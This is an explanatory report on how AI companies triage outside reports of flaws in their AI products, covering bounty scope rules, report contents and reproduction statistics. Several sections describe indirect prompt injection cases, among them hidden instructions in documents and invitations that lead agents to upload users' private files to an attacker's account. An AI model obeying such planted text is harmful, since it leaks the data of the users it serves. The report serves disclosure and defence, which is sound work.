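# How companies respond when outsiders report vulnerabilities in their AI products

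## What happens when an outsider reports a flaw in an AI product?

Vulnerability response is the work a company does after someone reports a security weakness in one of its products. That person is often an outsider, such as an academic, a security firm or a customer. Software makers have handled such reports for decades, and companies that sell AI products have largely adopted the same procedure.

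A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a product's security rules, for example by reading another user's data. "Flaw" is a broader term, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate an explicit or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system.

### The basic terms

Many AI products are now agents, systems in which a language model can use tools to read mail, open links and run code. An agent has access to data worth stealing, and an attacker can use the agent's tools to send that data out.

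Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the product. In the indirect form, the attacker places it in content that the model will read for someone else, such as an email or a shared document. In an early example from 2024, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer found that Google's assistant for Gmail, Slides and Drive was open to the indirect form (SC Media, *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say*). The victim of an indirect attack has done nothing unusual, and according to Google's AI security team, the attack may not even need any input from the user (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

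Such text works because a language model takes in a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from the material the model is meant to work on. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that people without its privileges can trick into using those privileges on their behalf.

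A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce output its rules forbid. The user is the attacker, usually works in their own session, and need not involve anyone else's email.

Companies look for these weaknesses themselves through red teams, which are people or programs that attack the company's own product. According to Gavish, Google uses both specialists, who act out attacks against realistic user profiles, and automated systems, which generate and refine far more attacks than people could. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for valid reports. Google calls its own a Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) and has one for AI.

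Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw to the vendor privately and publishes it after the vendor has had time to fix it. Publication often comes with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label for one known vulnerability that lets vendors, customers and newspapers be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Many vendors are authorized to assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in their own products.

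The company and numbers in this running example are invented. The company sells an email assistant, an agent that reads its user's mail and calendar and can send messages. An outsider reports that text in a calendar invitation can lead the assistant to send the user's data to someone else, and says this worked in 3 of 10 tries.

### The path of a report

Official guidance for software covers most of what should happen after an outsider reports a flaw. The most recent is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in July 2026 with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It covers software makers and online services in general.

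**Receipt.** CISA and its partners recommend acknowledging a report within a set time, such as two to three business days. They also recommend keeping the reporting channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident. Reports usually go to a product security incident response team, or PSIRT. The *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2020), published by FIRST, an international association of such teams, describes three ways to organise one. A centralised team triages reports and writes the fixes itself. A distributed team is a small core that collects reports and passes them to engineers in the product groups. A hybrid team combines the two. The distributed form suits a company with many products, but its drawback is that the PSIRT does not manage the engineers who must investigate and fix the flaw.

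**Scope check.** The response team checks whether the programme covers the product and the kind of flaw. The calendar report describes private data leaving the user's account, so it looks like a security matter. If the reporter had only got the assistant to write something obscene, the report would more likely belong with the safety team, which handles harmful content.

Someone then tries to reproduce the flaw. At Google, Gavish writes, the trust, security and safety teams reproduce each new vulnerability, check for duplicates, classify the technique and the impact, and assign owners. This step has become harder for a reason that has little to do with AI products themselves. People now use language models to write reports, so bad reports, which used to look bad, can now look well constructed. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of the problem, identifies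 the new bottleneck as deciding whether such a report describes a real vulnerability.

The response team and the product engineers assess the flaw's severity, estimating how much harm it could do and how urgently they must act. CISA and its partners warn against assuming that customers have switched on the protective settings a vendor recommends. For the email assistant, the engineers would want to know what data could leak and whether the user would see it happen.

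**Containment.** The company can limit the damage before it has a lasting fix. It might stop the assistant from reading invitations sent by strangers, or require the user to approve any message to a new address. Product engineers usually make these changes. Google can make several of them by editing a configuration, which Gavish says is faster than refreshing a model.

Product engineers fix the application, but if the model itself has to change, the people who train it must help. Handling guidance from GCVE, a vulnerability-numbering initiative, makes testing staff responsible for confirming that a fix works and breaks nothing else. CISA and its partners suggest letting the finder check it too. They also tell development teams to look for other vulnerabilities of the same class, and ask that senior leaders be told about recurring classes. The company then agrees on a publication date with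 the finder and, where appropriate, issues a CVE.

**Coverage review.** At this point the company can ask whether its own tests should have caught the flaw, and why they did not. The red team and the engineers who maintain the automated tests are best placed to answer. There is little published guidance on this step. FIRST describes most product vulnerabilities as "quality escapes", meaning defects that got past the checks before release, and the lifecycle diagram in GCVE's guide shows lessons from each case feeding back into preparation. Neither passage describes a routine review of test coverage, and "coverage review" is this report's label, not an industry term. Companies may well hold such reviews under other names, but they publish little about them.

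**Gap-closing task or prioritisation decision.** Suppose the review finds that the red team had tried hostile text in emails but never in invitations. The company can assign someone to add invitations to the tests, with a criterion for when the work is done, or it can record a decision to do this later or not at all because other work matters more. These two labels are also informal. The nearest established idea is FIRST's "risk acceptance", in which a team acknowledges a risk and takes no action unless it materialises. Product managers and security leads probably make this choice together, because testing competes with other work for the same engineers' time, though that is an inference from how companies divide budgets.

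In practice, companies don't always follow this order. A company that fears an attack is under way will contain the problem before debating its severity, and companies can reopen a closed case when new evidence appears.

### Why AI products strain the procedure

The procedure was developed for bugs in code. A typical bug appears whenever someone supplies the right input, is located in a particular file, and disappears when an engineer corrects that file. The calendar flaw is harder to reproduce because language models usually produce varying outputs, so the same invitation can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If the true success rate is 3 in 10, as the reporter found, an engineer who tries once has a 70% chance of missing the flaw and may close a valid report.

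An attacker can also put the same request to a language model in countless ways, so blocking the sentence the reporter used does not stop reworded versions. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, has a dependable remedy because programmers can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. To address this, Google generates variants of each catalogued attack and uses them to train and test its defences.

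The product also changes without a code release. A company can retrain its model, rewrite the standing instructions the model receives, or adjust a filter, and any of these can alter how the assistant treats an invitation. An attack may therefore stop working even though nobody has fixed the flaw, and it may later work again.

Retraining also makes it harder to say when a flaw is fixed. Google measures a defence by running simulated attacks with and without it, and Gavish reports that hardening Google's Gemini model lowered the rate of successful attacks. That is a real improvement, but a software engineer would not normally close a ticket because a bug occurred less often. Gavish says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes a similar judgment from the British agency that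 it may never be possible to mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

### Does AI security need a procedure of its own?

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, think the mismatch is fatal. The group, which includes researchers at IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Germany's federal information security office, argues that existing reporting methods are "doomed to fail" when people apply them to AI security. General schemes for reporting AI incidents will not do, because they record harm. The OECD format on which draft standards build has 29 fields, none of them about the attacker's capabilities. Cybersecurity reporting does deal with attackers, but the group finds seven differences that stand in its way:

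- Companies keep models and training data confidential, so outsiders often cannot check a reported attack as they could check published code.
- The main attacks work on almost any model, so a list of weaknesses adds little to what everyone already knows.
- Attacks succeed query by query, which could produce far more incidents than a process involving engineers, lawyers and press officers can absorb.
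- Defences are immature, and there may be no fix to recommend.
- The cause may lie in the data, in a reused model or in code, and investigators may be unable to prove which.
- The same model serves very different purposes. Confusing red with green matters more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout.
- AI attacks blur into ordinary hacking. A thief can copy a model by querying it many times or by stealing the file.

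Agents, the group adds, make most of this worse, since they have more ways to go wrong and more components to blame.

Much of this is right about AI and less damaging to vulnerability response than it sounds. Bieringer and colleagues are chiefly concerned with sharing incidents between organisations so that others can learn from them. Confidentiality is a serious obstacle there. It is a much smaller one for a company investigating its own assistant, which has the model and can inspect its configuration. (A company that rents its model from a supplier is in a worse position, and may need the supplier's help.)

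The argument that these weaknesses are universal is also less convincing once weaknesses are distinguished from vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product. Models' tendency to confuse data with instructions is a well-known weakness. The outsider has found that this assistant reads strangers' invitations and can then send data out, which is a specific problem in one company's product that the company can address even if the model remains as easily confused as before. A working group on AI told the CVE Board, which governs the programme, that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The same distinction also eases the concern about volume. A thousand successful invitations may all exploit a single vulnerability,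 since the CVE Program separates vulnerabilities by whether a vendor can fix them independently, and prescribes a single identifier where that is uncertain.

Security institutions continue to extend the existing system for handling software flaws to AI. The CVE Program forbids using the type of technology, including AI, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier. CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry for prompt injection, with a caution that indirect injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes a route for AI flaw reports into the platform that the university's CERT Coordination Center already uses for software. Professional Security reported that the NCSC and Britain's AI Security Institute started from the NCSC's ordinary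 disclosure toolkit when they considered how to handle reports of bypassed safeguards.

None of this proves that the extended system works well, since institutions tend to extend what they have, but it does count against the view that the system is doomed. The experience described in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also counts against that view. The paper says that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, but that companies can usually implement a fix once they know. It recommends the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity already has.

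Bieringer and colleagues' argument is hardest to rebut on disclosure. An embargo, the period of silence before publication, makes sense if a patch will arrive and make publication reasonably safe. If the email company retrains its model and the attack still works occasionally, publishing the invitation's text would help imitators, but saying nothing would leave customers unaware of a risk they could avoid by disconnecting their calendars. The CVE Program solves part of this problem by recommending an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so the company could warn customers without publishing the attack. But the programme also advises against treating the bypass of an inherently imperfect detector as a vulnerability, so a new wording that gets past the company's filter might not qualify. Bieringer and colleagues propose that companies collect harmful prompts and release them in batches,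 which gives vendors time to strengthen their defences but does little for customers using the assistant in the meantime.

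## Which reports does a company accept as vulnerabilities?

The scope check is often quick, and it determines who will look at a report. If the response team classifies the calendar report as a security matter, it goes to engineers who can change what the assistant reads and where it may send information. Safety staff, who work on training and filters, may have no say over the product's network settings. The response team can also reject a report.

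Companies may reject a report, even a correct one, for several different reasons. The product may belong to another company. For example, GitHub tells people who find flaws in the Copilot Chat extension for Visual Studio Code to report them to Microsoft, which maintains it. The vendor may also regard the behaviour as the user's own choice, or may already know about the problem. In its bug bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic warned that it would probably close many reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, as duplicates because it was already working on a broader fix.

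In hard cases involving AI products, the decision depends on whether the company judges a report by its technique or its effect. GitHub judges by effect. It pays nothing for a demonstration that hostile text can influence Copilot's output, but the same technique may qualify if it exposes data from another customer's repository or produces an unauthorised action. The calendar report would qualify under a rule like GitHub's.

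### The rules at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) on 6 October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google had previously handled AI reports inside a programme for product abuse. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* presents the separate AI programme as a way to make scope and rewards clearer to researchers.

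According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are all outside the scope of Google's AI bug bounty programme. Yet Google accepts attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval or modify a victim's account, and prompt injection is an obvious way to do either. Google therefore seems to pay for what an attacker achieves with an injection, not for the injection itself. Under Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, tampering with training data likewise counted only if the model's output then changed the state of a victim's account or data.

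OpenAI runs two public programmes. Its Security Bug Bounty takes conventional vulnerabilities, and in March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that may not meet the security criteria. Oddly, the calendar flaw belongs in the second, because OpenAI lists a stranger's text hijacking a victim's agent and leaking the victim's data as a safety issue, provided the attack works at least half the time. The label probably matters less than it would elsewhere, because the teams that triage submissions can move a report from one programme to the other. OpenAI may also accept flaws outside its list, case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so scope depends partly on whether a fix exists.

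On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme to new submissions and directed them to its public bug bounty, which covers infrastructure and code (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address. The rules do not mention prompt injection. They do allow an outcome between acceptance and rejection, in which Anthropic can choose to pay $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

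Anthropic runs separate programmes for certain jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (a technique that works across a wide range of questions) if it extracts detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply to join. In mid-2026 Anthropic opened another programme for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its Claude Fable 5 model.

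The table compares the published rules. "Not named" means that the rules leave the reporter to work it out.

| Kind of report | Google AI VRP (October 2025) | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Anthropic's programmes (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text makes an agent leak a user's data | In scope as a data leak | In scope by name | Not named; flaws in infrastructure and code are in scope |
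| A stranger's text makes an agent do something harmful | In scope if it modifies the victim's account or data | In scope if the harm is plausible and material | Not named; flaws in infrastructure and code are in scope |
| Access to features or data without permission | In scope | Goes to the Security Bug Bounty | In scope |
| Theft of the model or company secrets | Model parameters in scope | Proprietary information in scope, including about the model's reasoning | Not named |
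| Ordinary jailbreak | Out; use in-product reporting | Out | Out of the main programme; separate email address |
| Jailbreak with severe potential harm | Out | Occasional private campaigns, for example on biological risks | Separate programmes for biological and hacking risks |
| Unwanted content without security impact | Out; use in-product reporting | Out | Out of the main programme; separate email address |
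| Denial of service | In scope if persistent | Not named | Out |

The three companies largely agree on ordinary jailbreaks. They differ more on the calendar flaw, which is more dangerous for an ordinary customer. OpenAI names the scenario in its rules, and Google names its effects. A researcher reading Anthropic's rules has to decide whether hostile text that moves data through a badly restricted network connection is a flaw in "infrastructure" or an issue with "model content and responses".

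### What other vendors accept

These three companies are unusually explicit. The best evidence for the wider industry comes from *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The researchers took 264 companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each company's reporting policy on bug bounty platforms, in search results and on its own website. They found policies for 168 of the companies. For the other 96 (36%), they found no reporting channel, not even a security email address.

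Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI issues in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and coded what each one did. Two of them separately coded a random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. The results differed greatly by type of vendor. About 48% of model providers addressed AI explicitly and only 8% lacked a reporting channel, while 68% of data science and machine learning platforms lacked one.

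Acceptance depended heavily on how a policy described the flaw. All nine policies that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it, and all eight that mentioned authorisation accepted reports of authorisation flaws. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 policies (71%), jailbreaking in 3 of 11 (27%), and hallucinations in 1 of 7 (14%, though the paper also gives 17%).

These percentages are based on so few companies that one vendor changing its position would move the jailbreak figure by nine points. Only ten of 264 companies, about 4%, said that they accept prompt injection reports, so the 71% figure does not mean that most AI vendors do. Many others may accept them without saying so. For example, the coding tool Cursor had a policy that did not mention AI, but it still patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. The data also stop in August 2025, before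 any of the rules in the table above took effect.

The overall pattern is more robust than the exact numbers. Vendors readily accept AI flaws described as a broken security rule, but accept them much less readily when they are described by the name of a trick or an unwelcome output. Their stated reasons for excluding flaws fit this pattern. Vendors based eight exclusions on a lack of demonstrable impact, seven on the behaviour being expected, five on poor reproducibility, four on low risk and two on the flaw being impossible to patch.

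Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 319 publicly reported incidents involving the same vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of those incidents and misinformation another 15%, and few vendors accept reports of either. Many of these harms involve no attacker, and the incident database depends largely on press coverage, so it would miss a data leak that a company quietly fixed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the scope rules are aimed at the wrong problems. The researchers recommend that companies track such harms through dedicated channels, without promising a technical fix, and that the 36% publish at least an email address.

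### Should jailbreaks count?

Google has explained its exclusion of jailbreaks more fully than most. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, looked back on more than 140 reports about Google's generative AI products, about one in six of which led a product team to make a change. They gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess.
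- It is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same, and Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.
- The supply may be infinite, and stopping all of them may be infeasible.

Researchers had been telling Google to "do more", and Brown and Jaycox acknowledged that jailbreaks have negative effects. They planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to rate and deduplicate them, but did not promise to widen the scope.

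The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds for most jailbreaks but not for the worst ones. Coaxing an obscene poem out of a chatbot harms nobody else, but someone who extracts instructions for a weapon endangers people who have never used the product, even if it all happened in one session. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to accept this, since both pay for jailbreaks concerning biological threats. Quartz (2026), reporting on the lifting of export controls on two Anthropic models, relayed the company's view that the episode had shown that the industry lacked a consistent approach to evaluating jailbreaks.

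Impact may also be easier to assess than it was in 2024. Anthropic's draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks scores how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is classed as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is an early draft and covers only one kind of harm, but it shows that impact can sometimes be assessed even when doing so is hard.

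Duplicate reports are a problem for a payment scheme, but they are a poor reason for not receiving reports at all. Anthropic's biology programme deals with much of this problem by paying only for techniques that are both new and universal, and that get answers to a fixed set of harmful questions. Rewording somebody else's prompt presumably earns nothing. 0DIN's *Program Scope* describes another arrangement, in which a bounty programme for generative AI accepts jailbreaks on one track and attacks on applications on another.

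Jailbreaks can be reworded endlessly, but that alone doesn't justify excluding them, because indirect prompt injections are just as easy to reword and Google accepts reports of the data leaks that result. The difference is in how each can be fixed. When an agent leaks data, engineers can restrict where it may send anything, which stops many differently worded attacks at once. With a jailbreak, the harm is in the text itself. A filter on the model's output is about the closest equivalent, and attackers can keep probing it.

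The strongest practical argument for a narrow scope is the volume of reports. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its programme for open-source software, after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). That programme covers ordinary code, and jailbreaks are, if anything, easier to produce in bulk. A company that paid for each one could leave its staff with no time for reports like the one about the calendar invitation.

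Google has good reasons to exclude ordinary jailbreaks from a general bounty, but those reasons don't apply to severe jailbreaks, and a company still needs someone to read the reports it receives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's finding that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it supports this. Restricted programmes with a high threshold seem to be the best available compromise, although they are less open. Brown and Jaycox describe Google's attitude to ordinary disclosure as "we buy bugs, not silence", but participants in Anthropic's biology programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has resolved it.

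### The Claude Files API case

Disputes about jailbreaks are at least about policy, but treating a data leak as a jailbreak because it also begins with a prompt is a more worrying error. This happened to the security researcher Johann Rehberger in October 2025, and he describes the case in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

Anthropic's Claude could run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited internet access. By default, the sandbox could reach only a short list of approved addresses, mostly sites that distribute software packages. The list also included Anthropic's own programming interface, which accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account for which the sender has a key. Rehberger showed that a document containing hidden instructions could lead Claude to collect a user's private data and upload it to the attacker's account, up to 30 megabytes at a time.

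Rehberger reported this on 25 October through HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's programme. An hour later the ticket was closed as explicitly out of scope, on the grounds that this was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." In an update on 30 October, he wrote that Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and said the ticket had been mistakenly closed because of a "process hiccup".

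Anthropic appears to have published no account of its own, so Rehberger is the public source for both the rejection and the correction. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* also reported the reversal. Neither Rehberger nor TechRadar explains who made the first decision or what the hiccup was.

Anthropic's disclosure policy of 7 October 2025, then in force, covered technical vulnerabilities such as misconfigurations, but excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and content issues with prompts and responses. Rehberger's report fits both descriptions, because it starts with an adversarial prompt and ends with data leaving through an overly permissive network setting. A reviewer who matched only the first half to the exclusions would close the ticket, and would be following the policy's text fairly closely. This explanation is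 an inference, but the speed of the decision is consistent with it.

The second half should have decided the matter. Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This self-contained engineering change would stop this route however the attacker worded the instructions, without any improvement in the model's judgment. This was a vulnerability under the CVE Program's definition, which covers a weakness in a particular product.

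Anthropic was slow to change the wording. It next revised the policy in February 2026, when it added a rule about AI-written reports but kept both exclusions. The May 2026 rules no longer include the exclusion for adversarial testing. This is an improvement, since a triager can no longer reject a report merely because the researcher attacked a model. However, the rules still do not name the scenario that caused the trouble.

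In January 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days later the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrated much the same route. The victim connects a folder of confidential files and uploads a document with hidden text, and Cowork sends one of the files to the attacker's Anthropic account without the user having to approve anything. PromptArmor ran its main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a different scenario, it also got data out with Opus 4.5, which was more resistant to prompt injection.

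PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger found but had not fixed it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) repeated this but placed the original flaw in Claude Code, although Rehberger had found it in Claude's chat product. Anthropic had warned Cowork's users to avoid giving it access to sensitive local files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that this was a lot to ask of non-programmers, especially when Anthropic was also encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops.

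The wrong scope decision does not explain the whole delay in fixing the vulnerability. Anthropic corrected the decision within five days, but more than two months then passed without a fix before PromptArmor's demonstration. Anthropic may have judged the risk tolerable in a preview, or it may have been working on a more general remedy, but outsiders cannot tell.

### What follows from a wrong decision

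If Rehberger had accepted the first answer, the consequences would have been larger. A company normally rates the severity only of reports it has accepted, so a closed ticket gets no rating. Without a rating, engineers have no reason to prioritize the flaw, and nobody is responsible for fixing it. Nobody looks for variants, and the red team never learns that its tests missed something, because a coverage review starts from a confirmed flaw. When the company builds another product on the same component, its engineers will probably not check for the flaw, because the closed ticket won't be on their list of known problems.

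The company also loses control over when the problem becomes public, because a researcher whose report is out of scope has little reason to wait before publishing. Rehberger's post includes the correction as a later update, so the post was evidently public within five days of his report. He withheld the exact text of the attack, but another researcher might have published it.

These losses are hard for the company to notice, since a misfiled report produces no further paperwork. Somebody has to complain, as Rehberger did, or reread the rejections. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the email company rejects 400 reports a year as out of scope and a second person spends 15 minutes rereading each, for a total of 100 hours. If one rejection in a hundred is a mistake, the company recovers four real vulnerabilities at 25 hours each, which seems worthwhile for flaws that expose customers' mail.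 If one in a thousand is a mistake, each vulnerability takes 250 hours to find, and it would make more sense to reread only the rejected reports in which data leaves an account or the agent acts for someone other than its user.

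## How does a company confirm that a report is real?

Once the response team accepts the calendar report as a security matter, an engineer has to make the assistant leak data again. Engineers usually find the cause of a flaw by watching an attack run, and they need a working attack to test the fix.

Companies know what to ask for when someone reports a vulnerability in ordinary software. Microsoft requests the product and version, any special configuration, code that demonstrates the attack, and steps to reproduce it "on a fresh install". A fresh install would be of little use for testing an email assistant, because the attack may need a full mailbox, a connected calendar and a user who has just asked a particular question. Even if an engineer recreates these conditions, the model may respond differently than it did for the person who reported the attack.

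Google ran into this problem early, with the more than 140 reports it received about its generative AI products in the year to late 2024. It paid out over $50,000 for them. Brown and Jaycox describe the share that led to product changes, about one in six, as similar to the rate across Google's wider reward programme, so AI reports were apparently no less useful than others. (The other five in six were not necessarily false, since companies also close accurate reports as duplicates or as out of scope.)

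These figures predate most of today's agents, but the difficulty Brown and Jaycox describe remains. Staff sometimes could not reproduce an attack even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. They could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, whether the report was mistaken, or whether the attack worked "once every hundred times" and they should keep trying. More attempts help if the attack rarely works, but if the engineer's setup is wrong, the company needs better information from the reporter.

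### What should a report contain?

A product name alone gives a company little information about which system a report concerns. Longpre and colleagues use Claude as an example. Anthropic offers it in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, the version, the access route and the location, which can affect what law applies. Most reporting forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text field. Brown and Jaycox add that even closely related models can respond differently to the same query.

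The table applies this to the email assistant. It combines what companies request with inferences from how such an agent works.

| Detail | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model, version and mode | A newer model, or the same one in a longer reasoning mode, may ignore the hostile text |
| Access route | The company may filter content in its web product but not in its programming interface |
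| Settings | The reporter may have turned off the step in which a user approves outgoing messages |
| Connected tools | Without calendar access and permission to send mail, the attack cannot work |
| Memory | A saved preference, such as always accepting invitations from clients, may make the assistant more compliant |
| Full conversation | The attack may depend on what the user asked just before, or on several earlier exchanges |
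| Number of tries and successes | An attack that worked once in 200 tries needs far more testing than one that worked every time |

Customers often can't see which version of an online product they are using, so the exact time of the attack may be the best substitute for a version number. A conversation identifier is better, if one is available. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells reporters how to display this identifier with a short chat command and asks them to include it. For a hacking event in early 2026, Microsoft also asked participants to flag the conversation with the product's feedback button and describe how they expect the system to behave.

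With an identifier, the company can look for the original success in its logs instead of waiting for another one. If the logs show the assistant reading the invitation and then sending data to a stranger, the attack has worked at least once, even if it fails whenever the engineer tries it. But logs only record how the product behaved that day, and Microsoft pays only for flaws that still work on the latest version. Logs may also contain private mail, and in 2024 Google was still looking for ways to gather the necessary metadata while protecting users' privacy.

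### How much should a form ask for?

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of developers, security agencies and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields, in the one OpenAI used on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53, in the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers who find flaws wanted short forms and warned that long ones would discourage reporting. The people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team.

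The comparison suggests that this conflict is real but that a longer form is an inefficient way to learn more. The researchers also counted the kinds of information that each form explicitly requested. OpenAI's 7 fields covered 11 kinds, Anthropic's 9 to 20 fields (depending on the answers) covered 10, and MITRE's 53 fields covered 19. These counts don't measure how well reporters answered, but they show that a company can shorten a form considerably without giving up much.

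The researchers' own form, FLARE-AI, has up to 30 fields, 6 of them required, and shows only the questions that earlier answers make relevant. Reporters can add a session identifier, steps to reproduce the flaw and statistics on how often it appeared. This is a sensible compromise, although Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form speeds up triage or attracts more reports. Reporters don't have to say how many times they tried to produce the flaw, and those who skip that question may be the ones who don't realise it matters. A company can ask them later if they left an address and kept the conversation.

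### How many tries are enough?

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and that one try does not affect the next. The chance that a single try fails is 1 − p, so the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works with probability p on each try, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once, the engineer needs enough tries to bring that figure down to 5%, which is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. An attack that works 1% of the time requires 299 tries.

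| True success rate | Chance that 10 tries all fail | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

An engineer who gives up after ten failed tries will confirm nearly every attack that works 30% of the time but miss nine in ten of those that work 1% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing a 1% attack work at least once, the engineer needs 299 tries, which take about 25 hours at five minutes each, including resetting the test account. A company that wants to confirm rare attacks has to automate the repeats.

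The same formula gives the highest success rate that remains plausible after a run of failures. At the 95% level, after n failures and no successes, it is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 5%. This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After twenty straight failures, an attack could still plausibly work about 15% of the time, and the company would need 300 straight failures to bring the limit down to 1%. The reporter therefore learns very little from "we could not reproduce this" unless the company also gives the number of tries.

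In the running example, the engineers recreate the reporter's setup and see the assistant leak data in 6 of 20 tries. One leak would have been enough to confirm the report, but the 20 tries together also give an estimated success rate of 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 15% to 52%. This interval includes every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 30%, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of tries. The reporter's 3 successes in 10 tries give the same estimate but a wider interval, from 11% to 60%. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the interval's width takes about four times as many tries. The company may need that precision later to show that a fix has lowered the rate.

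The arithmetic assumes that every try starts from the same conditions. If the assistant remembers the first invitation, it may treat the second differently, so the engineers should restore the mailbox and memory before each try. The arithmetic also can't correct a wrong setup. If the attack never works on the version in the laboratory, 299 failures there don't show whether it works on the version that customers use. Before starting a long series of tries, the engineers can check the logs or ask the reporter to run the attack again, which takes less work.

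### Should companies pay only for reliable attacks?

OpenAI avoids most of this work by setting a threshold. Its Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of a victim's agent being hijacked only if the hijacking is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement gives no such figure for the programme's other categories.

The rule makes triage much easier. Staff have a 97% chance of seeing an attack that works half the time if they try it five times, so they can confirm a valid report in one sitting. They also have a clear reason to turn away someone who saw something odd once. But with a 30% success rate, the calendar flaw would fail the test even though it is dangerous. An attacker who sent the invitation to 1,000 users could expect about 300 leaks, and even an attack that worked 1% of the time would yield about ten. An attacker who wanted one particular person's mail could send ten invitations,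 and if the tries were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one worked. Failed tries do little harm to the attacker unless somebody notices them. The success rate is therefore a better measure of how easy a flaw is to confirm than of how much harm it could do.

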